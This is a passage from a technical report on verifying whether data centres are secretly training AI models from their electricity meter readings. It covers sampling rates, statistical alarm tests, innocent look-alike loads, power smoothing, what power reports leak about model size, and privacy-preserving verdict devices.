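This factor is zero when the window contains a whole number of cycles, because the rises and falls cancel. Otherwise, it is at most 1 ÷ (π*fτ*), because a sine never exceeds 1. Making the window ten times as long reduces this limit to a tenth of its value.

The table applies the formula to a 30 MW swing at about 1 Hz. For the longest windows it gives an upper bound, because the exact value depends on how much of a cycle is left over at the end of the window.

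| Averaging window | Share of the swing that remains | Remaining swing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 98% | 29.5 MW |
| 0.5 seconds | 64% | 19.1 MW |
| 1 second | 0 | 0 |
| 1 minute | At most 0.53% | At most 159 kW |
| 15 minutes | At most 0.035% | At most 10.6 kW |
| 1 hour | At most 0.009% | At most 2.7 kW |

For an hourly average, the remainder is 30 MW ÷ (π × 3,600), which is under 3 kW. Real training power changes more abruptly than a smooth wave, but the remainder would still be only a few kilowatts. A 0.5% meter error on a 100 MW site is 500 kW, nearly 200 times as much. Reporting hourly readings to more decimal places wouldn't help, because they are also much too far apart to show a one-second rhythm.

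A one-second window makes training harder to detect even when the meter is nearly free of noise, because it removes a 1 Hz rhythm but keeps 86% of a fluctuation at 0.3 Hz. The tracker compares each frequency with the others in the same frame, so the training line falls below the slower fluctuations around it.

The limits of two readings a second and half a second depend on the cadence the researchers assumed. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) describes an AI chip whose power draw cycled about once every 20 seconds (0.05 Hz) during training. A reading every five seconds would record that rhythm, and a ten-second average would preserve 64% of the swing. But the standard tracker would miss it, because it doesn't search below 0.3 Hz and its 16-second frames are shorter than one cycle. A verifier could use longer frames to search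 lower frequencies, but the tracker would then follow changes in the cadence less closely.

Hourly figures can still show whether the load follows a daily pattern. But overnight batch work can level out an inference site's load too, so a flat load is much weaker evidence of training than the rhythm visible in faster reports.

### Combining a day of readings

To avoid flagging honest sites every day, Kimpson and colleagues let evidence accumulate over many five-minute stretches before the test raises an alarm.

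The verifier first compares the score for each stretch with the scores of 5,000 simulated stretches in which inference was the main job:

*p* = (1 + the number of inference stretches that scored at least as high) ÷ 5,001

An ordinary stretch has a *p* of around 0.5, while one with a stronger rhythm than any of the 5,000 has a *p* of about 0.0002. The verifier then converts *p* into a multiplier:

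*e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*)

It multiplies the values of *e* together as the day goes on and raises an alarm if the product exceeds 1,000.

| *p* for a five-minute stretch | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.0002 | 35 |

Two stretches with the strongest possible evidence give a product of about 1,250, so an obvious training run could trigger an alarm within ten minutes. With weaker evidence, such as a *p* of 0.01 for every stretch, the alarm would come after five stretches.

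At an honest site, about three quarters of stretches have a *p* above 0.25 and reduce the product. Occasional high scores raise it again, and the average multiplier is 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the product has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever exceeding 1,000. This holds no matter how long the verifier watches, so the verifier can check the product after every stretch without creating extra false alarms. In 2,000 simulated days of honest operation, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with the guarantee.

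The guarantee assumes that, at an honest site, one stretch's score doesn't help to predict the next. A real site might break this assumption if, for example, a pump with a steady rhythm raised the scores for weeks. The verifier would need recordings from that site to check how false alarms behave there.

The researchers also simulated operators who knew the test and tried to avoid it. Most disguises had little effect. Against one of the two most effective, the day-long test caught every run within six hours. Against the other, it caught only 44% within an hour and 87% within a day. For about one run in eight, the evidence didn't grow on average, so watching for longer wouldn't have helped.

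In small-scale training, those disguises required 93–267% more computing to reach the same result. Tuning the settings of the honest and disguised runs separately reduced the lower figure to 81%. These figures come from a language model with 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the extra computing for a leading model could be quite different. Nearly doubling the computing needed would deter many companies, but a state with plenty of spare chips might accept it.

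### Innocent rhythms

The tracker detects a training-like rhythm, and other kinds of work can have one. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that didn't train a model:

- a program that performs complete training steps but discards every update to the weights
- a program that calculates how the weights should change but never changes them
- a repetitive calculation unrelated to AI
- the oscillation of a chip's power controller
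- inference requests that arrive at regular intervals

They ran three classifiers on these loads, using the tracker's score and several measures of rhythm and shape. All three had separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly, but each labelled at least 97% of the traces from every innocent load as training.

Better analysis of the same readings can't completely solve this problem, because any test must treat two jobs with the same power trace alike. More frequent readings might separate some of the loads, but they wouldn't separate real training from a program that performs every training step and then discards the result. An operator with nothing to hide is unlikely to run such a program, so regular inference and repetitive non-AI work are the more practical concerns.

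Power controllers may matter less at a large site, because the controllers on separate chips don't oscillate in step, so their fluctuations partly cancel. This argument doesn't apply to overnight batches of inference if the servers work through them in step.

Gravitational-wave researchers face a similar problem and keep catalogues of the frequencies that their own instruments produce. A verifier could compile such a catalogue for each site, but it would need access to the equipment. It could also compare an alarm with recorded signatures of the operator's declared work. In either case, an alarm from the tracker is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a violation.

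Sites with permission to do some training are harder still to verify. The tracker would detect permitted fine-tuning as well as prohibited training, and it can't measure the size of a run. To estimate that, the verifier would need an energy total, which only loosely limits how much computation the site could have done, as discussed earlier.

### When smoothing removes the rhythm

Operators often smooth their power draw to protect equipment and the grid. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites grid-connection requirements that limit how strongly a site's demand may oscillate, including some limits that depend on the frequency of the oscillation. A site that complied with such limits might show no clear training rhythm at its main meter, even if the operator had never thought about verification.

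There are several ways to smooth the power draw. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes supercapacitors, which suit swings shorter than a second because they can charge and discharge very frequently with little wear. It also describes an Nvidia "power burner" mode, which makes power fall more gradually when a job ends. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) tests a unit that stores energy in the rack and uses it to slow changes in the power drawn from the grid. The prototype can deliver up to 10 kW, needs no change to the training software and contains $3,500 of parts. At that price, parts for 100 MW of buffering would cost $35 million, so smoothing whole sites is at least conceivable.

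In the simulations, smoothing that halved the swing around any one frequency lowered the detection rate by at most 0.02. Removing 90–100% of the swing around 1.0–1.2 Hz lowered the rate to between 0.45 and 0.63. Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate a site that flattened its load completely, but they acknowledge that this would erase the rhythm from the meter's readings.

If stored energy smooths the load, the verifier can move the meter to a point between the storage and the chips, where the load is still uneven. A meter on the storage equipment would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, as in the designs by Jensen and colleagues and in *EasyRider*, the verifier would need many more meters and closer access to the machines.

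Moving the meter won't help if the chips fill the pauses with extra work, because the load is then steady wherever it is measured. At a site that uses software to do this, a missing rhythm is no evidence that training didn't take place.

### How far to trust the simulations

The lack of real measurements affects both kinds of error. Ko and Zhu found that the output of their training model resembled public power traces and matched the experience of data centre engineers, but they couldn't check it numerically against data from a large AI site. If real cadences are slower or power swings are smaller, the tracker could miss more training than it does in the simulations.

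The false-alarm rate is even less certain, because Kimpson and colleagues set the tracker's threshold using their own model of inference, which they haven't compared with measured traces. A real inference site whose power fluctuates more regularly than the model's could exceed the threshold far more than 1% of the time. They suggest setting the threshold from recordings of the actual site when it is known not to be training. They also plan to measure training on many chips with an external meter, but don't yet have the equipment.

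### Why results from single chips don't transfer

Several studies have classified real workloads on actual chips with high accuracy. They show that training has a distinctive physical signature, but the features they use may not be detectable at a site's main meter.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) reached 97% classification accuracy with a current probe on one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, taking 10 million readings a second, and tested the classifier on models absent from its training data.

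Most of the useful detail didn't require such fast readings. When the researchers kept only one reading in every 256, accuracy fell by two percentage points, to about 95%. This doesn't show that a slow meter would work, because the reduced rate was still about 38,000 readings a second, or 19,000 times the tracker's minimum. The probe also doesn't respond to fluctuations slower than 34 Hz, so it can't directly measure a once-a-second rise and fall in the current. The classifier relies on faster changes, the clearest of which comes from the optimiser update, the part of a training step that changes the weights. The update is quieter than the calculations before it because the chip spends most of that time moving data.

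In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) achieved 98.2% accuracy with only one reading a second, a rate at which the site-level tracker mostly fails. This was possible because each reading contained nine measurements from inside the chip, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. These can reveal training without showing individual steps. For example, memory use tends to change differently over time in training than in inference. The study covered 1,404 runs on nine chip models, and its classifier worked almost as well on chip models that were not in its training data. But a verifier would have to trust the chip's own counters, and a site meter provides only one of the nine measurements, power.

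Reports still need to show some history of how the measurements change. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and measured the ratio of calculation to data moved to and from memory. In 101 of them, the ratio was within the range typical of training, so a single snapshot of the chip's activity would not have distinguished many of these jobs from training.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a smaller study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), used power readings from a single chip. Its classifier learned only from training runs of Llama language models. It rated the training of Qwen, another language model family, as similar to Llama training, and rated inference and the training of an image model as less similar. Training of BERT, an older type of language model, fell near the boundary. The results suggest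 that related models share a power signature, but that a verifier can't expect every kind of training to look the same.

| Study | What it measured | Readings per second | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 10 million | 97% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters on each chip, in machines with up to eight chips | 1 | 98.2% accuracy |
| *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* | Power of one chip | "High-frequency" | Recognised training of an unfamiliar language model family |
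| Kimpson and colleagues | Total power of a simulated site | 2 or more | At least 96% detection, without averaging |

A site meter differs mainly in that it measures the combined power of thousands of chips. Changes that last a millisecond are unlikely to line up precisely across a site, and the power supplies between the chips and the meter smooth them further. Whatever remains is too fast for a meter that takes ten readings a second, so the detail that Gargiulo and Kulp used is mostly lost.

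The cadence, by contrast, is weak on a single chip and strong across a large site. Kimpson and colleagues found that it changed the power of one A100 by only about 0.4%. A chip training alone doesn't have to wait for others to exchange results, so it lacks the deep pauses that occur in a large run. Single-chip measurements therefore can't show whether the tracker would work at a large site.

Power measured at the wall can also differ from the chip's own reading. Rahman and Tajdari compared readings from a smart plug on a desktop computer with those from the chip inside. During ordinary work, the best simple formula for predicting one from the other had a typical error of 38 watts. They tested only one computer, without the cooling, storage and network equipment of a data centre.

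Classifiers can fail even when the chip stays the same. Kimpson applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to new recordings from an H200. One labelled every stretch of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed one hidden training run completely. So a classifier's high accuracy on one collection of workloads is a poor guide to its performance on workloads its designers didn't include.

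### Coarse amplitude may cost less than coarse time

The tracker needs frequent readings, but it may not need precise ones. Kimpson and colleagues' site model includes slow sampling and averaging but not amplitude quantisation, the rounding of readings into bins, so its results can't show directly how wide the bins could be. A classical result about detecting weak signals in noise suggests that they could be surprisingly wide.

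Suppose a weak rhythm raises the power by a small amount *s* at certain moments, while other activity causes random fluctuations with a standard deviation of *σ*. The fluctuations follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and are independent from one reading to the next. Now reduce each reading to one bit, which records only whether the power was above or below its long-run average. Without the rhythm, half the readings are above average. With it, the probability becomes approximately

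½ + *s* ÷ (*σ*√(2π))

For example, if the rhythm adds 0.3 MW and the random fluctuations have a standard deviation of 3 MW, about 54% of the readings are above average instead of 50%. One reading is almost no use on its own, but the difference becomes clear over hundreds or thousands of readings.

To compare this with exact readings, count each reading above average as +1 and each one below as −1. The rhythm shifts the mean of these values by (*s* ÷ *σ*) × √(2/π), and their standard deviation is close to 1. With exact readings, the shift is *s* and the standard deviation is *σ*. The strength of the evidence from each reading depends on the square of the shift divided by the standard deviation:

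exact reading: (*s* ÷ *σ*)<sup>2</sup>

one-bit reading: (2/π) × (*s* ÷ *σ*)<sup>2</sup>

The one-bit readings keep 2/π, or about 64%, of the evidence. The verifier can make up the loss by collecting π/2, or about 1.57, times as many readings. About eight minutes of one-bit readings would provide as much evidence as five minutes of exact readings.

Ordinary bins would lose less information. If the site's random fluctuations have a standard deviation of 3 MW, and so a variance of 9, rounding to 5 MW bins adds about 5<sup>2</sup> ÷ 12, or 2.1, to that variance. The verifier would then need roughly 23% more readings. Rounding hardly matters if the rhythm's power swings are much larger than the bin, as in the first section's example.

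Coarse timing can do much more damage than coarse power values. A one-second average removes a rhythm at exactly 1 Hz, and collecting more of the same averages can't bring it back. Over five minutes, one-bit readings taken twice a second add up to 600 bits, while one-second averages recorded with 16 bits each add up to 4,800. But the smaller report could be better evidence of training. A smaller report doesn't necessarily reveal less, because the rhythm that helps the verifier may also hint at the model's design.

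This inference from theory is untested at real sites. Power fluctuations there may not be Gaussian or independent, and the average power can shift by several megawatts as the weather changes the demand for cooling. A one-bit report would have to adjust for such shifts, or every reading might fall on the same side of its threshold. Rounding can also distort strong oscillations and create false rhythms, which might cause more false alarms.

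A very steady site is also difficult, because the theory depends on random fluctuations carrying readings across bin edges. Suppose the power normally stays within 0.1 MW of 92.5 MW, and training adds a swing of 1 MW. With 5 MW bins, every reading would be "90–95" and the report would not show training's rhythm. An operator who knows where the edges are could also try to keep its power inside one bin. The verifier's meter could counter both problems by adding a random amount before rounding, as in the dithering method for energy totals.

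Kimpson and colleagues' simulation would be a good place to test these ideas. Rounding its readings before passing them to the tracker, with and without the added randomness, would show how detection and false alarms change with bin width. The result would then need checking against measurements from a real site.

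## What a power report lets an observer infer

A report that helps the verifier can also help a competitor or a foreign intelligence service that obtains it. As the one-bit readings showed, a report's size is a poor guide to what it reveals, but it does limit how much information the report can reveal.

### The most a report can leak

Leakage is how much a report improves an observer's guess about something the operator wants to keep secret. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, measures it by allowing the observer one guess. Without the report, the best strategy is to name the most likely value of the secret. The report raises the chance of being right, and the leakage in bits is

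log<sub>2</sub>(chance of guessing correctly with the report ÷ chance without it)

Each bit of leakage doubles the observer's chance of guessing the secret. In one of Smith's examples, a program reveals the last five digits of a random 32-digit binary number. The observer's chance of guessing the whole number rises from 1 in 4.3 billion to 1 in 134 million, a 32-fold increase, so the leakage is five bits.

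A report with *K* possible values can leak at most log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits. The observer can decide in advance what to guess for each value the report could take. None of these *K* guesses is more likely to be right than the best guess without a report, so the report can raise the chance of guessing the secret correctly at most *K*-fold. Smith shows that the leakage reaches this limit when every value of the secret is equally likely and the report contains no randomness.

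A series of *n* such reports has *K*<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, so it can leak at most *n* log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits. It often leaks less, because a second report may only repeat the first. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) gives an upper bound for several outputs that depend on the same secret, but no lower bound.

The limits for one day at a 100 MW site are:

| Report | Calculation | Most it can leak |
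|---|---|---|
| Hourly figures in 20 bins of 5 MW | 24 × log<sub>2</sub> 20 | 104 bits |
| One-bit readings, two per second | 172,800 × log<sub>2</sub> 2 | 172,800 bits |
| One yes-or-no verdict | log<sub>2</sub> 2 | 1 bit |

A single energy total for 90 days, reported in steps of 1,000 MWh, has 217 possible values at this site and can leak 7.8 bits. Hourly figures for the same period could leak about 9,300 bits.

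These limits are too low for anyone to steal a large model through a power report. A one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, so even the one-bit readings would take about 127,000 years to transmit it. The limit would hold even if a spy at the site sent messages by switching jobs on and off. But 172,800 bits a day is 21.6 kilobytes, and Baker and colleagues warned that a few kilobytes could be enough to reveal an algorithm.

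### Why a few bits can be the sensitive ones

The limit doesn't measure how valuable each bit is. A steady site might report "90–95" for every hour of the day, and a competitor would learn almost nothing new from those reports, even though they can carry up to 104 bits. The first "40–45" after two months of "90–95" could mean that a training run has finished.

The iteration cadence is another small but valuable piece of information. Kimpson and colleagues' tracker distinguishes 23 frequencies, so identifying one takes at most log<sub>2</sub> 23, or about 4.5 bits. A day of one-bit readings can hold more than 38,000 times as much.

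An average can also hide a serious leak. Smith describes a program that reveals a secret number if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise reveals only that it isn't. By the traditional measure, which is based on the observer's average uncertainty, about seven eighths of the information stays secret. But one time in eight, the observer learns the whole number. An operator assessing a power report should therefore consider how much it reveals on the most revealing day as well as on a typical one.

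How much a report leaks also depends on what the observer already expects. According to *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010), checking one guess against a random 64-bit password leaks about 3.5 × 10<sup>−18</sup> bits on average, because the answer is almost certain to be no. If yes and no were equally likely, the check would leak one bit. Similarly, a competitor learns almost nothing from a report that a busy data centre used some electricity last month, but a report that its power fell sharply on 1 June could settle a question to which the competitor had thought yes and no equally likely.

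How much a verifier can learn from a series of questions depends on the type of question. Smith compares guessing a password with a binary search, in which the observer repeatedly asks whether the secret is above or below some value. Ten wrong guesses rule out only ten passwords, whereas ten well-chosen above-or-below questions can divide the possibilities into 1,024 groups, enough to locate a site's power between 0 and 100 MW to within 0.1 MW. Because single-bit answers can add up in this way, an operator who agreed to provide them would be wise to fix the thresholds beforehand.

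### What the cadence reveals about the model

The length of a training step depends on how much arithmetic it contains. For a language model, a common approximation is

operations per step ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens in the batch

A model's parameters are its weights, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token (a word or part of a word). Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Working out how the weights should change takes about four more operations per active parameter, for a total of about six.

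An observer who knows what chips the site has can estimate the operations per step from the cadence. Suppose 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, averaged over the whole step, and the power trace shows one step a second. Each step then contains 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. If the batch has 4 million tokens, the model has

4 × 10<sup>18</sup> ÷ (6 × 4 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>11</sup>

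or about 170 billion active parameters. The evidence that training took place is therefore also a clue to the model's size.

The cadence doesn't determine the size by itself, because a smaller model with a larger batch could take just as long:

| Tokens in the batch | Active parameters |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 333 billion |
| 4 million | 167 billion |
| 8 million | 83 billion |
| 16 million | 42 billion |

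A competitor that trains its own models would have some idea which of these combinations are sensible, and could also use the length of the run. A 30-day run at one step a second has about 2.6 million steps and 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the competitor assumes 20 training tokens for each active parameter, the only solution is a model of about 290 billion parameters, trained on 5.9 trillion tokens in batches of 2.3 million. This estimate doesn't require knowing the batch size, but it depends heavily on the assumed 20 tokens per parameter.

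Other errors could be just as large. If the chips achieved only half the assumed speed, the model would be half the size. If the 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations included repeating the first part of each step to save memory, each parameter would require about eight operations per token instead of six, and the estimate would fall from 167 billion to 125 billion. Kimpson and colleagues note that the cadence also varies with the hardware, the connections between chips and the way the operator divides work among them.

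Changes during a run may be easier to interpret. If training slowed from one step a second to one every two seconds while average power stayed about the same, the developer might well have doubled the batch size. A competitor could notice this without knowing how many chips the site has.

With exactly two readings a second, the minimum for the tracker, a rhythm of 1.2 Hz can look the same as one of 0.8 Hz. For the site in the example, with a batch of 4 million tokens, this means the model could have either 139 or 208 billion active parameters. The tracker can detect training in both cases, so slower sampling gives the operator a little privacy without weakening the test. Five or ten readings a second would remove the ambiguity.

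### How separate reports add up

A changing load can reveal more than the bin width suggests. Suppose a site reports hourly power in 5 MW bins. Its computing equipment draws a steady but secret amount, and its cooling draws an extra 0.4 MW for each degree that the outside temperature rises above 15 °C. The report changes from "85–90" to "90–95" as the temperature rises from 21 °C to 22 °C. At 21 °C the extra cooling drew 2.4 MW and the total was below 90 MW. At 22 °C it drew 2.8 MW and the total had reached 90 MW, so the steady part of the load must be between 87.2 and 87.6 MW. Anyone with a weather record and a rough model of the cooling system could make this calculation.

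Running totals also reveal more when the operator sends them often. With steps of 5 MWh, an observer can subtract one daily total from the next to get the day's average power to within about 0.2 MW. Daily totals would track changes in utilisation closely, while a single total after 90 days would reveal only the average for the whole period.

An observer can also use subtraction to work out one site's power draw from group figures. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, give the example of a database that releases only average salaries. If it releases a new average after one person leaves, anyone who knows the number of people can calculate that person's salary. Suppose ten data centres draw an average of 62 MW, and the average falls to 58 MW when one leaves the group. The missing site drew 10 × 62 − 9 × 58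 = 98 MW, provided that the other nine didn't change. National totals could likewise reveal the draw of a large site that opened in a country with few others.

A power report reveals less about each activity when it combines many independent ones. Smith considers an election in which each voter is equally likely to choose either of two candidates. With one voter, the published tally reveals the vote. With six, an observer has a 7 in 64 chance of correctly guessing everyone's vote from the tally, and the chance keeps falling as more people vote. An inference site that serves thousands of customers is like a large election, since its total power reveals little about any one of them. A site devoted to a single training run is more like the one-voter election, because its total power mostly reflects that run.

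Outside information can narrow the possibilities further. Suppose a site reports "80–85 MW" and a competitor uses Epoch AI's ratio of 2.44 watts at the meter for each watt used by AI chips. The competitor would calculate that the chips were drawing 33 to 35 MW, enough to run 33,000 to 35,000 chips at full load if each can draw 1 kW. It might infer from satellite images of the cooling equipment that the site was built for more, and estimate from shipping records that the site has 50,000. It would then conclude that the operator was running its chips at about two thirds of their maximum power. The competitor could also use the chip count to improve an estimate of model size from the cadence.

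### What household meters show

Researchers have studied privacy in much more detail for household electricity meters. Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*, used a year of readings from 1,589 suburban homes in Upper Austria, 1,208 of which had enough data. They trained classifiers to infer eight characteristics, such as whether a home was large or had a swimming pool. They tested the classifiers on single weeks of data from other homes, with readings spaced 15 minutes to seven days apart.

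Accuracy fell unevenly as the intervals grew longer. It changed little between 15 minutes and one hour, fell for most characteristics between two hours and one day, and changed little after that. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the score for identifying family homes fell only from 0.57 to 0.54 when the interval increased from 15 minutes to one hour. That increase removed three quarters of the data, from 672 readings per week to 168, but gave the residents almost no extra privacy.

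The classifier identified both large homes and homes with swimming pools better than guessing would, even with only one energy figure for the whole week. Longer intervals had less effect on identifying large homes than on detecting pools. Large homes tend to use more electricity all the time, while detecting a pool depended more on when the household used electricity.

A data centre's size or average utilisation is the equivalent of a large home, and would remain visible in very infrequent reports. The training cadence is a more extreme case of the swimming pool, since even a one-second average can erase it. The comparison is rough because the classifiers learned from about a thousand labelled homes, and no competitor has comparable records from a thousand large AI sites. However, a single training run can dominate a site's load, while few appliances dominate a home's.

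Other studies tried to identify individual appliances. Eibl and Engel (2015), in *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy*, examined methods that look for sudden jumps in a household's power use. According to Radovanovic and colleagues, they found that detection was less accurate when the interval between readings was longer.

In *Enhancing User Privacy by Preprocessing Distributed Smart Meter Data*, Reinhardt, Englert and Christin (2013) compared rounding with less frequent readings. They used 1,555 daily power traces from 35 types of appliance, each measured at its own socket, and tested how often a classifier could identify the appliance type.

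| Readings available to the classifier | Appliances identified correctly |
|---|---|
| One per second, to the nearest watt | 90.5% |
| One every 400 seconds | 73.8% |
| Averages over 400 seconds | 78.9% |
| One per second, in 180-watt bins | 58.1% |
| One every 400 seconds, in 180-watt bins | 37.7% |
| None (random guessing) | 2.9% |

Rounding protected privacy better than reading the meter less often, and it changed the data less. The appliances were slightly easier to identify from averaged readings than from single readings taken at the same intervals. This fits earlier work by the same group, which found that an appliance's average and maximum power were the best clues to its type. Averages preserve much of that information.

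Averaging would hide a training run's cadence but not the site's utilisation. Rounding hides more when the bins are large relative to the load. Rounding to the nearest 180 watts turns everything below 90 watts into zero, so a laptop can't be distinguished from a router. A 5 MW bin could likewise hide a small experiment, but not the start of a 60 MW training run.

### What sensors have recovered from neural networks

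Some operators may worry that power data could reveal the model's weights or its users' conversations. Researchers have recovered this kind of information from physical signals, but with sensors that were much closer to the chip and far faster than a site meter.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, held a probe against a small Nvidia computer and measured its electromagnetic emissions 20 billion times a second. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image-processing network. Recovering every layer of a large model remains much harder, mainly because of the computing required.

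They also placed an antenna 25 to 100 cm from a consumer graphics card running a language model with about a billion parameters, and took 4 million readings a second. The signal showed how many tokens the model generated and that larger batches took longer. From a metre away, through glass, they could narrow down the values of individual weights, but only by assuming they already knew the neighbouring ones. They describe this as a proof of concept that isn't yet practical, and note that metal shielding would block the signal at this distance.

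Kimpson and colleagues cite work that recovered the architecture of neural networks, meaning the type and arrangement of their layers, from a chip's magnetic field and from data travelling to and from its memory. Gargiulo and Kulp mention studies that reconstructed users' text from models with many specialised parts, known as experts. Such a model sends each token to a few of its experts, and the choice of experts gives clues about the token.

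| What the sensor revealed | Position of the sensor | Readings per second | Could a site total reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in one layer of a small network | At the chip | 20 billion | No realistic prospect |
| Tokens generated and effect of batch size | 25–100 cm from the chip | 4 million | Only if many chips worked in step |
| Training, inference or non-AI work | On one chip's power cables | 10 million | Yes, but from slower changes |
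| Training cadence (simulated) | At the site meter | 2 or more | Yes |

The last column is a judgement based on how thousands of loads add up. A single weight affects a chip's power so little and so briefly that other chips' activity would hide the effect. The power used to answer one user would likewise be hidden by the power used to answer others at the same time.

Pauses to save the model's weights or test its progress could affect every chip at once, as the training cadence does, so they might be visible at the site meter. Their timing could reveal how the developer organises a run. Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate such pauses, so it is unclear how easily an observer could identify them.

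Because of this difference in speed, the operator could also protect itself simply by insisting that the meter contain a physical filter that removes fluctuations faster than, say, 10 Hz. The filter would leave the cadence intact for the verifier but remove the much faster signals that the close-range studies used. Without it, the operator would have to trust that the verifier's meter wasn't secretly recording at a higher rate.

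### Noise instead of rounding

Adding random noise to the readings protects them differently from rounding. Rounding makes all values in a bin look identical, but it reveals for certain which bin the true value is in. A site that uses 89.9 MWh in an hour files a different report from one that uses 90.1 MWh. With suitable noise, either site could produce any report, though some reports would be more likely from one than the other.

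Differential privacy is a precise version of this idea. Alvim and colleagues describe it for databases that differ in one person's data. For a power report, the operator first has to decide what change it wants to hide, such as an extra 5 MWh in one hour. The report satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every possible set of reports,

probability with the change ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × probability without it

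and the same holds with the two cases reversed. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At zero, the report is equally likely with or without the change. Alvim and colleagues prove that ε-differential privacy also limits the one-guess leakage that Smith defines, but they point out that answers with ε near zero are practically useless.

Ordinary rounding can't satisfy this definition for any ε, because crossing a bin edge makes a previously impossible report certain. The dithering method from the section on rounding doesn't satisfy it either, because a site that used exactly 90 MWh would never report 95, whereas one that used 90.8 MWh sometimes would.

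The usual way to satisfy the definition is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. To hide a change of size Δ, the operator adds noise with a typical error of √2 × Δ ÷ ε. The table shows the results for a change of 5 MWh in one hourly figure. The third column is for an observer who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the change happened.

| ε | Typical error (MWh) | Observer's highest possible confidence | Highest detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate |
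|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 7.1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 95% | 20% |
| 4.5 | 1.6 | 99% | 90% |

The last column follows from the definition. A test based on the report can raise an alarm at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> times as often when the change happened as when it didn't. With ε = 1 and a 1% false-alarm rate, the verifier can detect the change at most 2.7% of the time, whatever software it uses. Detecting it 90% of the time at the same false-alarm rate requires an ε of at least 4.5. A competitor who saw that report would have almost no doubt about the change either.

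The noise can't hide a change from competitors while revealing the same change to the verifier, if both see the same report. It can, however, hide brief events while revealing long ones. Suppose a site adds noise with ε = 1 to every hourly figure for 90 days. The errors partly cancel, so the typical error in the sum of 2,160 figures is

√2,160 × 7.1 MWh ≈ 330 MWh

A hidden job that drew 5 MW throughout would use 10,800 MWh and be obvious to a verifier that could otherwise predict the site's energy use. But an extra 5 MWh in a single hour would be very hard to detect. These noisy figures are much better for the verifier than hourly figures in 5 MWh bins, which could hide all 10,800 MWh.

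By the same reasoning, noise gives little protection to long-running loads. The values of ε add up across reports, so a job that affects 24 hourly figures, each with ε = 1, has a combined ε of 24, which is almost no protection. An observer who averaged 30 days of figures could estimate a steady load to within about 0.26 MW. An operator could hide a 5 MW job lasting 90 days, with ε = 1, by releasing only a single total with a typical error of about 15,300 MWh. But a verifier would then have little chance of detecting a hidden job of that size.

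Adding noise is also an inefficient way to hide the cadence. In the detection study by Kimpson and colleagues, the simulated meter took 20 readings a second with an error of about 0.5% of the average reading. In the range of frequencies the tracker searches, the training trace's own irregular fluctuations were about 1,000 times as strong as this meter noise. Strength here grows with the square of the size, so the noise would have to be about 32 times as large, or 16% of the average reading, to match those fluctuations. At a site that averages 90 MW, that is about 14 MW of error per reading, and the cadence might still be detectable. Enough noise to hide the cadence from a competitor would also defeat the verifier's test.

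The operator and the verifier also have to agree on who generates the noise, because the operator could choose negative values for the hours when it ran hidden work, and the verifier could record the noise and subtract it later.

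## Releasing only a verdict from a device both sides trust

Rounding and noise hide the same things from the verifier as from a competitor. A device at the site can avoid this problem by testing the full readings and releasing only a one-bit verdict. But the verifier then has to believe a result it can't check, and the operator has to entrust its most detailed power data to a machine that a rival helped build.

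### From the meter to the verdict

The design joins parts that researchers have mostly proposed or tested separately:

1. The parties fix a meter to the supply cable and seal it. The meter adds a digital signature to each batch of readings, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check.
2. A small computer beside the meter, the local processor, checks the signatures and runs the agreed test on the day's readings.
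3. The processor calculates a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the readings without revealing them. The operator stores the readings.
4. The processor signs a message containing the date, the verdict, the commitment, a code that identifies the test software, and a random number that the verifier sent that morning. The operator inspects the message and passes it on.
5. In a dispute, the operator hands over some of the stored readings, and the verifier checks them against the commitment.

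The verifier's random number stops the operator from resending an old, favourable verdict. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, recommends the same precaution for reports from secure chips.

A commitment is a hash with a random number mixed in. A plain hash wouldn't hide coarse readings, because if an hourly figure can fall in only 20 bins, an observer could hash all 20 possibilities and see which one matches. Mixing in a long random number, which the operator stores with the readings, leaves too many possibilities to try.

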